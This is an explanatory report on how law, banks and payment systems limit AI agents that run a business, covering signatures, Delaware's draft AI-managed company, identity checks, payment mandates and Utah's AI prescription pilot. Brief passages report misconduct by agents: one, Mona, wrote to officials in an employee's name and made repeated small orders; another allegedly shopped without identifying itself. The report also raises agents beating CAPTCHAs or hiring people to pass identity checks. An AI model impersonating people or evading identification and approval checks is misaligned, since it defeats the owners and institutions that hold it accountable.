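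The European Union gives a qualified electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The signer needs a certificate in their own name and must keep sole control of the means of signing, so they can't hand it over to an AI agent. Companies can instead use an electronic seal, which software can apply automatically. A seal shows that a document came from the company and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't replace a signature where the law requires one. Most commercial contracts in Europe need neither. In Germany, however, a fixed-term employment contract needs a handwritten or qualified signature, so a Berlin bakery hiring someone only for the summer needs a person to sign.

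The last row of the table concerns what the other party will accept, rather than legal form. UETA doesn't oblige anyone to deal electronically, and a landlord unfamiliar with a new company may want the owner to guarantee the rent personally. An AI agent couldn't give that guarantee, because it owns nothing. Online shops can also object to dealing with software. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an AI agent that, according to Amazon, shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself.

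### An order, a lease and a new company on one day

Suppose the bakery's owner plans to open in Ohio. She gives an AI agent a budget and tells it to set up the business, but nobody has formed a company yet. At 9 a.m., the agent orders $400 of flour in the name of "Crumb LLC". At noon, it clicks to sign a five-year lease in the same name. At 3 p.m., it submits the certificate meant to create Crumb LLC under Delaware law.

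The flour order is a valid contract without a handwritten signature, but it binds the owner. Crumb LLC couldn't become a party at nine because it didn't exist yet. When someone makes a contract for a company that doesn't exist yet, American courts usually hold that person liable, unless the other side agreed to hold only the future company liable. The software can't be liable, so the owner owes the mill $400. The company can take over the contract later, for example by accepting the flour and paying for it, but the owner normally stays liable until the mill releases her.

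The lease has the same problem, and it is also incomplete because the landlord hasn't acknowledged their signature before a notary or a similar official. Ohio law requires this for leases of more than three years. The AI agent's click can't replace that acknowledgment, so a human has to complete this step on the landlord's side. A court might still enforce the lease if the bakery had moved in and paid rent, but it would be risky to install ovens on that basis.

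Whether the company exists depends on what the owner saw and approved before three o'clock. Delaware requires an "authorized person" to sign the certificate, and software isn't a person. If the owner read the form and told the agent to attach her signature, the signature is arguably hers, but if the agent typed her name without showing her the form, she hasn't signed or affirmed anything. The filing office can't see who typed the name, so it might well accept the certificate anyway, and the flaw might be discovered only in a later dispute. An agent could plausibly use someone's name this way, since Mona twice wrote to officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee.

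Changing the order of the steps avoids most of these problems. The owner reads and signs the certificate first. Once the company exists, she gives the AI agent written permission, on the company's behalf, to order supplies and negotiate a lease. An oral instruction may not be enough, because some states require written authority when somebody signs a long lease for another party. The flour order then binds only the company. So does the lease once the landlord has been to the notary, unless the landlord also wants the owner's guarantee. The project can't safely start until the owner has done her part, which takes perhaps ten minutes.

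### Delaware's draft law on companies run by AI agents

A committee in Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, has proposed a new type of business managed by an AI agent. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would call it an artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

The draft makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", so if enacted, it would remove the Restatement's objection that software can't be an agent in law. A flour mill dealing with an AIC wouldn't have to work out whose instrument the software was. The draft also replaces the search for somebody's state of mind with two presumptions. The first is that the AI agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". The second is that the agent intended its acts and any consequences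 an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. The first presumption could be very broad. A bakery whose manager is a model trained on much of the internet might have trouble denying that it knew about an obscure food safety rule.

People still have many jobs under the draft:

| Job | Who does it in an AIC |
|---|---|
| Running the business and agreeing contracts | The AI agent, which must document each action in a signed record |
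| Owning the company and supplying its capital | One owner, called the member, which can't be another AIC |
| Forming the company and signing official filings | The member |
| Acting for the member | An individual, called the member representative |
| Receiving lawsuits and official letters | A registered agent with a human officer generally present at its Delaware office |
| Suing in the company's name | Only the member |
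| Paying out profits | The AI agent or the member |
| Replacing the AI agent | The member, within 30 days, while running the business itself |
| Closing the company | Normally the member |

Under the draft, then, a company no longer needs a human manager but still needs a human signer. Whoever signs a filing affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. A member might argue that the AI agent can sign the company's filings, because the member may authorise an agent to sign on its behalf and the draft's definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. Even then, it isn't clear what a penalty for perjury would mean for software, and someone who lost money because of a false filing could still sue a member that knew about the error.

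In practice, an AIC would need at least two people before it could do business. One is the member representative, who must be an individual, defined in the draft as "a living human being". By accepting the role, the representative agrees that Delaware courts can hear cases against them over the company's business. The other is the officer at the registered agent, which must be a firm that serves more than 50 ordinary companies and has a staffed office in the state. Neither person has to approve any of the AI agent's contracts.

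Some public descriptions of the draft don't match its text. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who was its principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits, although the draft lets only the member bring one to enforce the company's rights. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, states that a contract would bind an AIC only if a compliance system could prove that the AI agent had authority. The draft contains no such condition, but it does assume that outsiders know what is in the company's public filings, including its stated purpose. If the AI manager of a bakery ordered a racing car, the seller would have trouble claiming it didn't know the company was a bakery.

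### The money behind an AIC, and the trial period

An AIC has to be "adequately capitalized" at all times. It must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for the work it does and pay its debts as they fall due. It must also pass two numerical tests. If *M* is a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State sets and *L* is everything the company owes, including possible future liabilities, then

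total assets > *L* + *M*, and cash and similar holdings ≥ *M*.

Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and an AI-managed bakery owes $30,000. The bakery needs more than $80,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash. Its oven and flour count towards the asset total but not the cash. Nobody may take profits out if the company would fail the tests afterwards.

If the company was adequately capitalised when the AI agent acted, the member isn't liable just because the company was its instrument. The member loses this protection if they used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which in the draft includes conduct the member should have known was illegal. The member also loses it if they let the company do business that they knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

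At first, AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, would decide who could take part. Each company would have up to 24 months for its test, and officials could suspend it immediately for breaking the rules. The applicant would have to swear that it could switch off the AI agent. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who was behind it, when the test would end and where to complain.

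An individual can own an AIC under the general rules, but only a Delaware entity can apply for the trial, so the bakery's owner would first have to set up an ordinary company. The draft also allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. If officials applied this literally, an AIC in the trial could sell bread to restaurants but not to individual customers, so a shop like Andon Market wouldn't fit into the trial.

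### Supporters, critics and the bill's progress

The case for the bill comes mainly from people involved in it. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever the law provides. They say that giving such an agent a legal form would let people bring claims against a known entity that has money behind it and that officials can stop. They expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States offers no lawful option. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Spotlight Delaware reports that she has also said a new type of company would be good for the state's revenue, about a third of which comes from company taxes and fees. Every AIC would owe $1,000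 a year.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee, said that when AI agents cause problems today, there is no clear party to hold accountable. That seems overstated for an ordinary purchase, where UETA and the Restatement both indicate that the user is accountable. His claim is more convincing when nobody can identify the user, or when the user has no money. The disclosure and capital rules would help in both cases, but only for businesses that choose to join the trial.

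Critics mostly object to the protection for owners. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it looked too generous and that its justification needed more work, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Zeberkiewicz answers that owners of any limited liability company get similar protection. The draft is stricter than ordinary company law in that it requires a minimum amount of capital, which Delaware does not require of most companies. But the state would have to set that amount before anyone knew how much damage an AI manager could do.

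Jenkins reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor, has the opposite doubt and questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. The capital rules give some reason for this doubt, because the member must keep adding money to keep the company adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. If the AI-managed bakery lost a lawsuit for $5 million, it would immediately fail the capital tests, and the member would seem to owe it the shortfall. Another clause protects the member from the company's debts, even "by way of contribution", and the draft doesn't make clear which clause prevails. An owner who wanted certainty would have to wait for a court to decide or for the legislature to fix the wording.

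Records that companies submit for the trial would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) treats this as a problem for public accountability. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about safety assessments and the role of industry. TechSpot reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states may do with AI.

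No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November, when Quinn said it was still a draft. State representative Cyndie Romer, who worked on the proposal, expects the legislature to consider it in 2027. The bill needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax. If it became law in June 2027, the trial could start as late as December, and the act would expire in June 2030 unless legislators extended it.

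## Opening accounts, proving identity and authorising payments

Once the bakery's company exists, the next step is to open a bank account. An AI agent can fill in most of the application, but the bank has to identify the company and the people behind it, a process bankers call "know your customer", or KYC. Even after passing the identity check, an owner may still have to approve every transfer from the account.

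### What a bank must know about its customer

American banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know who each customer is. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to obtain a name, an address and an identification number (a tax number for American customers) before it opens an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The bank can verify these details within a reasonable time after opening the account. It must also decide in advance what to do about customers it can't identify, including when to close their accounts.

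If the bakery's company applies, the company is the customer, even if an AI agent submits the form. The agent can't be the customer because a customer has to be a human being or an organisation that the law recognises. The bank can verify the company from its formation documents or a public database. Under this rule, the bank looks into the people who control the account only if those methods fail.

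A second rule does require banks to identify living people, whom it calls the company's "beneficial owners". FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, restates the definition, which covers every individual who owns at least 25% of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. No more than four people can each own 25%, so a bank has to identify between one and five people. If ten friends each own a tenth of the bakery, the bank still has to identify someone who runs it. The individual who gives the bank this information must certify that it is accurate.

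The rule assumes that a human runs every company, so a bank might not know whom to name for one of Delaware's proposed companies with an AI manager. The member representative would be the obvious candidate, but that person would not have to approve any of the AI's contracts.

Until February 2026, banks generally had to repeat the check whenever a company opened another account. Under FinCEN's order, they can rely on the first check unless they learn something that casts doubt on it or their own procedures require a new one. The bakery's second account at the same bank may therefore take less of the owner's time than the first.

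Neither rule requires anyone to visit a branch or take a selfie. A bank may instead compare an applicant's details with a credit bureau's records. The law requires a named person, but how much that person has to do depends partly on the bank.

Banks also want to know whether the applicant may act for the company. Under the account terms of Increase (2026), a payments technology company, whoever opens a business account states that they have this authority, and the bank may ask for a resolution from the company's governing body. Representatives have to prove their own identity too. According to Chase's *Get ready to open your business checking account*, someone applying under a power of attorney has to bring the original document and two forms of their own identification, and an AI agent has no passport or driving licence to bring.

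In the European Union, national laws based on a common directive govern these checks until July 2027, when a single regulation will set most of the rules. Banks identify the company and its beneficial owners, again with a threshold of about 25%, and if they can't find an owner, they identify a senior manager instead. They must also identify anyone who acts for the company and check that person's authority to do so. An agent could prepare the bakery's application in Dublin, but the bank would look for the company's human representative.

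### A business account application, item by item

Meow, an American company that offers business accounts through partner banks, has published guides for customers who want an AI agent to apply for an account. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) lists the documents needed, and *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026) goes through the form. Arvanaghi is Meow's chief executive, so the guides are better evidence of what the form contains than of how easy it is to complete.

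| Item | What the agent can do | What it needs from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, type, address and industry | Copy them from the formation documents | Nothing more |
| Tax number letter and certificate of formation | Find and upload them | Nothing, once they exist |
| Operating agreement, which shows who may sign | Draft and upload it | Only the owners can agree to it |
| Purpose of the account and expected payments | Estimate them from the business plan | Any plans that only she knows |
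| Emailed confirmation code | Read it and enter it | Access to the inbox |
| Each owner's role and share | Copy them from the operating agreement | Confirmation that the list is complete |
| Date of birth, home address and Social Security number | Type them in, where the provider allows it | Facts that only she knows, unless she has stored them |
| Legal agreements | Pass on the link | She reads and accepts them |
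| Photo ID and selfie | Pass on the link | Only she can provide them |
| Decision on the application | Answer follow-up questions | Perhaps more documents; the bank decides |

Some of these entries depend on how the owner sets up the agent. In Arvanaghi's April guide, the owner copies the emailed code into the chat, but in the June guide the agent has access to the inbox and reads the code itself.

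sai-builder, in *I Let an AI Agent Set Up My Payout Account*, found a similar division when an agent filled in the payment details for a website that sells digital products. The agent looked up the bank and branch codes, wrote the account holder's name in several scripts and corrected entries that the form rejected. It needed the author's account number, date of birth and address, none of which it could have found by searching. The author concluded that it also couldn't prove who the author was.

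Missing facts are easier to deal with than missing proof of identity. If the owner saves her date of birth in a file the agent can read, the agent can enter it on later forms without her. But she has to take a new selfie herself each time a provider requires one.

### The claim that agents open accounts "without human help"

Meow announced its service for agents in April 2026. The company's launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), listed "complete KYC, get approved" among the tasks a customer could give to an agent. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reported that no human had to initiate any action. AI Productivity's *AI Agents Can Now Open Business Bank Accounts Without Human Help* claimed that agents pass the identity check "without a human touching the keyboard".

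Meow's own guides contradict that last claim. In June, Arvanaghi called the identity check "the one step that requires a human, by design, not by limitation". The agent sends the owner a link to Plaid, a company that verifies identities for financial services. The owner then enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. These steps take about five minutes.

Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) describes the same limit from a customer's side. The writer gave an agent a single instruction and watched it work through the application until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to sign off. The article adds that the agent "isn't the legal account holder". Archetype is an investor in Meow and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the human's role, so its report that a human had to sign off is more credible than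 its praise for Meow.

People do more than the "one step". According to Meow's current instructions for agents, the user also opens a link to accept the legal agreements. After approval, the user sets a password and a second login factor, signs in and chooses the agent's permissions. People at the bank may be involved too. In the example in Meow's *How an Offshore Entity Opens a US Business Account*, a founder approves the application on her phone, and the partner bank's compliance team then reviews it overnight.

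Each beneficial owner of a company has to complete the check separately, according to Meow's *How do I handle beneficial ownership for joint ventures*. If one of the bakery's three owners can't do it until Friday, the application waits until Friday. Archetype writes that the whole flow takes about a minute, while Arvanaghi writes in an April guide that the account is typically ready within 48 hours. The minute presumably covers the agent's work but not the bank's decision.

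Some applications can go through without a new identity check. Crawford (2026) explains in *Founder Identity Verification* that Meow reuses an owner's verified profile when the same person adds another company. The second application still relies on a selfie the owner took earlier, perhaps months before, so an observer who saw only that application might wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't needed anyone to prove their identity. FinCEN's February order doesn't explain this shortcut, because the second company is a new customer even though the record of the owner's identity carries over.

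Meow's documents are also inconsistent about whether the AI model sees the owner's driving licence. In the April guide, the owner drags the licence into a chat with Claude, which reads the file and passes it on. In July, Crawford wrote that the licence image never enters the model's context. Meow may have changed the process, but an owner who cares about this should check what the agent asks for.

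Other companies have made similar announcements. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a product from Ant International, a payments company, as a business account that an agent can "hold". The account checks the agent's identity and lets the business intervene. Identifying the agent is useful, but it doesn't make the agent the customer under the banking rules.

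Catena, a start-up building a banking platform for agents, likewise advertises that agents can "get verified identities, open accounts, hold dollars". According to Bankless' *Circle Co-Founder Raise $30M to Build Banks for Agents*, each of these identities links back to a responsible human or business. Catena Labs' *Charter Application and Confidential Treatment Request for Catena Trust Bank, National Association* (2026) shows that the company applied in May to set up a national trust bank, which would not have federal deposit insurance. The public part of the application doesn't suggest that software would be the legal customer. Meow's website states that an AI agent can't be the verified holder of a business account.

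### Email addresses, phone codes and puzzles

Most websites don't need to know who their users are, so opening an ordinary online account takes less proof. It can still stop an agent, because some services forbid automated registration in their terms. GitHub, for example, requires a human to create each account but allows "machine accounts" if that person accepts the terms and takes responsibility for the account. An agent can then use the account every day without breaking that rule.

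Services use confirmation codes to check that whoever is registering controls an email address or phone number. An agent with its own inbox can read an emailed code, as in Meow's June guide. Phone codes are harder because many services reject numbers that aren't on an ordinary mobile contract, and getting a contract may require an identity check. If the code goes to the owner's phone, she has to pass it on to the agent.

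Many registration forms also include a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall* describes how a company run by AI agents failed to register with GitHub, GitLab and the website host Neocities because of CAPTCHAs. At mail.com, the puzzle never finished loading. Codeberg, another code host, rejected the agents' email address because its domain was on a list of disposable ones.

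The studio concluded that all of these barriers required proof that the user was a person. That conclusion fits the phone codes better than the email list, because a human with the same address would also have failed at Codeberg, and an agent with a more reputable address might have got through. The puzzles tested an ability that the studio's tools happened to lack.

Such puzzles may not keep agents out for long. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported software that solved every image puzzle they gave it from one widely used version of Google's test. On Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark covering 20 kinds of puzzle, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and the best agent 40%. Those agents are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current agents can do.

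An agent that can solve a sign-up puzzle still isn't allowed to register if the terms require a human. RepliBench, a set of simulated tests, includes some on passing identity checks, but an agent that passed them wouldn't be a lawful bank customer.

The studio says a person needs about two minutes to get past one of these barriers. It recommends that owners create the accounts an agent will need before the project starts and store the passwords in encrypted form. The bakery's owner might need one afternoon, with a phone at hand, to do this.

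### Electronic identities

National electronic identities, such as the BankID that the Stockholm café's agent lacked, are a much stricter check than a phone code. A Swedish bank checks who someone is before it issues a BankID, and the holder uses a phone and a code or fingerprint to log in and sign documents. BankID's terms forbid lending it to anyone else. When a company uses BankID to file something, one of its representatives signs, and if two directors may only sign jointly, both must sign.

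The EU is extending this approach. By the end of 2026, its member states must offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. These wallets should help owners identify themselves more quickly to a bank in another country, but owners still have to approve the use of their credentials.

Developers are also working on credentials that an agent could carry itself. These prove different things:

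- A personhood credential, an idea that a group of researchers set out in 2024, proves that some real person stands behind an account without revealing who it is.
- An agent identity like Catena's shows which person or business is responsible for the software.
- A payment mandate shows what that person has allowed the agent to buy.

A discussion forum that wants to keep out thousands of fake users might accept proof that each user is a real person. A bank also has to know the customer's name. A shop might know who owns an agent but not whether the owner wants the €3,000 mixer the agent is ordering.

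### Authorising a payment

An owner can give an agent access to an account without letting it spend freely. Arvanaghi's June guide describes three levels of access at Meow. At the lowest, the agent can only read balances and transactions. At the second, it can also prepare a transfer for the owner to approve or reject. At the third, if the owner accepts the risks, it can pay without approval. Meow's more recent instructions don't mention the third level, and say that transfers remain drafts until a person approves them.

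The same instructions let agents create single-use cards that can each spend up to $1,000 by default. They tell the agent to confirm with the user first, but this is a weaker safeguard than the approval of transfers, which a payment system can enforce even if the model overlooks an instruction. The limit also applies to each card rather than to total spending, so a cap of $1,000 per purchase would not have prevented Mona's repeated small orders for the café.

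Companies have legal reasons to keep confirmation screens. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that providers can't use their terms to remove a consumer's right under UETA to undo a mistake she had no chance to correct. PYMNTS reports that Ant also promises to cover all of a customer's losses when someone tricks an agent with a malicious instruction or the agent misreads an instruction. That might persuade an owner to approve fewer payments by hand, though a refund would still leave her without the flour she ordered.

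The owner can also give permission in advance. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* explains that new payment protocols try to let a shop verify that a user authorised a particular payment. One of them, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), covered two situations when Google introduced it in September 2025. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she expects to be away, she signs one beforehand that sets conditions, such as a type of product and a maximum price, and the agent may buy whatever meets them. Her digital signature shows that the mandate came from her and that nobody has altered it since.

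The card networks use tokens, which replace a card number with a code that works only in certain circumstances. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in April 2025, links such tokens to a particular agent, and Visa has a similar scheme. The bank can then see that software is making the purchase and apply the owner's limits. The owner has to register the card and give consent before the first purchase, even if the agent then makes it alone.

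European banks must also use strong customer authentication. For most online payments, the payer has to provide two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. The bank must also link this confirmation to the specific amount and recipient. Exceptions include many payments up to €30 and some larger ones that the payment companies judge to be low-risk. The bank can require confirmation even when an exception applies.

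A mandate signed in advance may not specify the shop or the exact price of what an agent later buys, so it doesn't fully fit the rule on amounts and recipients. Subscriptions avoid part of the problem because the customer confirms an agreement with a known company, which then collects the money. It is less clear how far banks can treat an agent's purchases from unfamiliar shops the same way.

A crypto wallet does not need a bank. Anyone who has its private key, a long secret number, can send its money, and software can create a key instantly. An agent can therefore control a wallet without an identity check, and can spend no more than the wallet's balance. People are usually still involved before and after a payment. The owner typically buys the currency from an exchange that has to identify her, and a supplier that wants euros has to convert it. A payment to the wrong address may also be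 impossible to reverse.

### One purchase with a 200-euro limit

Suppose the bakery is in Dublin and needs a dozen proving baskets, which hold dough while it rises. On Monday, the owner signs a mandate that lets the agent make one purchase of kitchen equipment by Friday, for at most €200 including delivery.

| What happens | Does the mandate cover it? | Does the owner have to act? |
|---|---|---|
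| The owner links her card and signs the mandate | It doesn't exist yet | Yes, with her phone and a fingerprint |
| The agent compares shops and fills a basket for €164 plus €12 delivery | Yes, the total is €176 | No |
| Her bank treats the payment as low-risk and lets it through | Yes | No |
| Her bank asks for confirmation instead | Yes | Yes, she checks the shop and the €176 in her banking app |
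| Delivery turns out to cost €39, making €203 | No | Yes, she has to approve the extra cost or choose another shop |
| After paying €176, the agent finds a useful €20 scraper | No, because the mandate allows one purchase | Yes, although the total would be only €196 |

The third and fourth rows are alternatives, and the owner can't know in advance which will occur. At €176, the payment is too large for the small-payment exception, so the outcome depends on the bank's assessment of the risk. If she plans to be on a long flight on Thursday, she should assume that the purchase might be delayed until she is available. A trial purchase for more than €30 would give her some idea of how her bank behaves, but not a guarantee.

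If the agent had €200 worth of digital currency in a wallet, it could pay without asking anyone, provided the shop accepted that currency. A €203 order would fail because the wallet wouldn't hold enough. The agent could still buy the scraper, or spend the whole amount on napkins, unless the owner had set further rules.

### Outdated friction, or a way to keep someone answerable

Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference that fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* lists warning signs that an agent doing legitimate work could easily produce, including activity around the clock and a burst of transactions soon after an account opens. If the bank then freezes the account, the owner has to explain what her software was doing,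 so the project can need a human again weeks after the account seemed ready.

FinCEN's February order supports part of this view. Banks had complained for years that checking the same owners for every new account was a burden with no matching benefit, and the bureau largely agreed, but it still requires banks to check owners the first time. The beneficial-owner rule exists because criminals and corrupt officials had used companies to enter the financial system anonymously, and software that can fill in forms quickly makes that easier.

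ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, warns that if people can form companies and open accounts entirely online, an AI agent could use a false name and a fabricated picture of a passport. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* suggests that banks might have to link every agent to a verified customer. Even Field Notes Studio, whose agents kept getting stuck, regards identity checks as an "accountability floor" that websites added on purpose.

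The accountability argument for requiring a human is strongest for the first check on a company's owners, because a court or the police can use that record to identify whom to look for. It is much weaker for a CAPTCHA, which at best shows that someone was at the keyboard without identifying them. Typing the same tax number into three forms doesn't hold anyone accountable, and agents can already do it. Reusing an earlier identity check, as Meow does, saves the owner time and keeps her name on the record.

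Requiring a person to take part doesn't ensure that they understand or run the business, though. ACAMS Today raises the possibility that an agent could hire someone to open a company in person. That person could pass a selfie check with their own face and a genuine passport while knowing nothing about the business. Telling an American bank that this person runs the company would be false, but the selfie check wouldn't reveal that.

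## Approvals reserved for a person by law, employers or AI developers

An agent with an open bank account may still need a person's approval before it acts. The requirement can come from a law, the business that runs the agent or the company that built it. An approval is a decision that an action may go ahead. The person who makes it needs authority over the action, enough information to judge it and a real power to refuse, and there has to be a record of the decision. If the bakery's agent pays for an oven and then asks the co-owner whether that was all right, her answer isn't an approval, because she can no longer refuse.

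An approval is different from a review or a signature. If a bakery's accountant reads a draft lease and warns that the rent is high, that is a review, and the owner may ignore it. The owner approves the lease when she decides to take the premises, and her signature then binds the company. People often approve and sign at the same time, but someone can sign a document without considering it, and an approval can be one word in a chat. If the accountant is on holiday, the owner can go ahead without the review, but the step can't go ahead without her approval.

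### Doctors, lawyers, engineers and auditors

Laws that reserve work for licensed professionals usually require a person to do something and also make someone answer for the result. These are typical American rules:

| Work | Must a person act? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing a medicine | Yes, a licensed prescriber authorises it, with exceptions such as emergency refills | The prescriber |
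| Filing a company's lawsuit in federal court | Yes, a lawyer signs after a reasonable inquiry | The lawyer, and usually the firm |
| Plans that need an engineer's seal | Yes, and the engineer must have supervised the work | The engineer |
| Auditing a listed company | Yes, a second senior auditor must approve the report before the firm releases it | The firm, which signs in its own name, and sometimes the individuals |

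An agent can draft all of these documents, but the professional who signs remains responsible for the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without checking the decisions. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### European rules on automated decisions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to "high-risk" systems, which developers must build so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. The business using the system must give that job to someone with the training and authority to do it. That person doesn't usually have to approve each decision, though the article is often described as requiring this. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, where two people generally have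 to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that filters job applications is generally high-risk under the Act, while one that orders flour is not.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and isn't limited to AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to review the decision. The article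 therefore sometimes requires a human to act before the decision and sometimes only afterwards, on request.

Europe's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist. A café with 30 applicants would struggle to make that argument. If nobody at Andon Labs looked at Mona's choice of baristas, the rejected applicants might have had a complaint under Article 22. A human who clicks "confirm" without considering the case doesn't satisfy the article either, because the guidelines require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would let businesses use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

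In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not backed by a treaty or inspections. American policy also requires human action to carry out a president's order to use them. Making someone answerable only after a nuclear strike would be little use.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

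Utah officials have begun to lift a legally required approval. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements for a pilot, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Utah can't waive federal law, so the pilot depends partly on the agency not intervening.

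The company Doctronic has an AI system that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It does not allow the AI to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

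A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, the system must pass the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

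The doctor's role shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The plan therefore requires no advance approval after patient 250, and patients may already have taken the pills when a doctor checks the renewal. The agreement still allows a doctor to be the named prescriber, and it protects that doctor from professional discipline if they only lent their name. Patients keep the right to sue Doctronic.

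Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. This figure is biased upward, because only the recommendations that the first doctor doubted seem to have had a second review. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered it overly cautious in 31% of these.

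Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If so, the 91% is less worrying. But the Utah Department of Commerce has set a higher bar for a second company, Legion, requiring more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but doesn't set a pass mark.

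About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but there was no robust evidence of benefits yet either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A doctor was still authorising every prescription, so the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and a doctor together. The sample is also small. If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026.

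### The medical board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because patients who keep getting refills without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

State officials refused, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer about current patients, but it relies on the approval that the pilot is designed to remove. The American College of Physicians objects to the later stage without that approval, and argues that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026),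 a consumer advocacy group, warns that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can also give an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. If refill requests often get so little review, the AI should be compared with a hurried doctor, although the office concedes that good national data on those reviews are scarce. It also concedes that missing test results matter most in chronic illness, and it proposed restoring some human steps. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to see a doctor after about 90 days, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, would come off the list of drugs the AI can refill.

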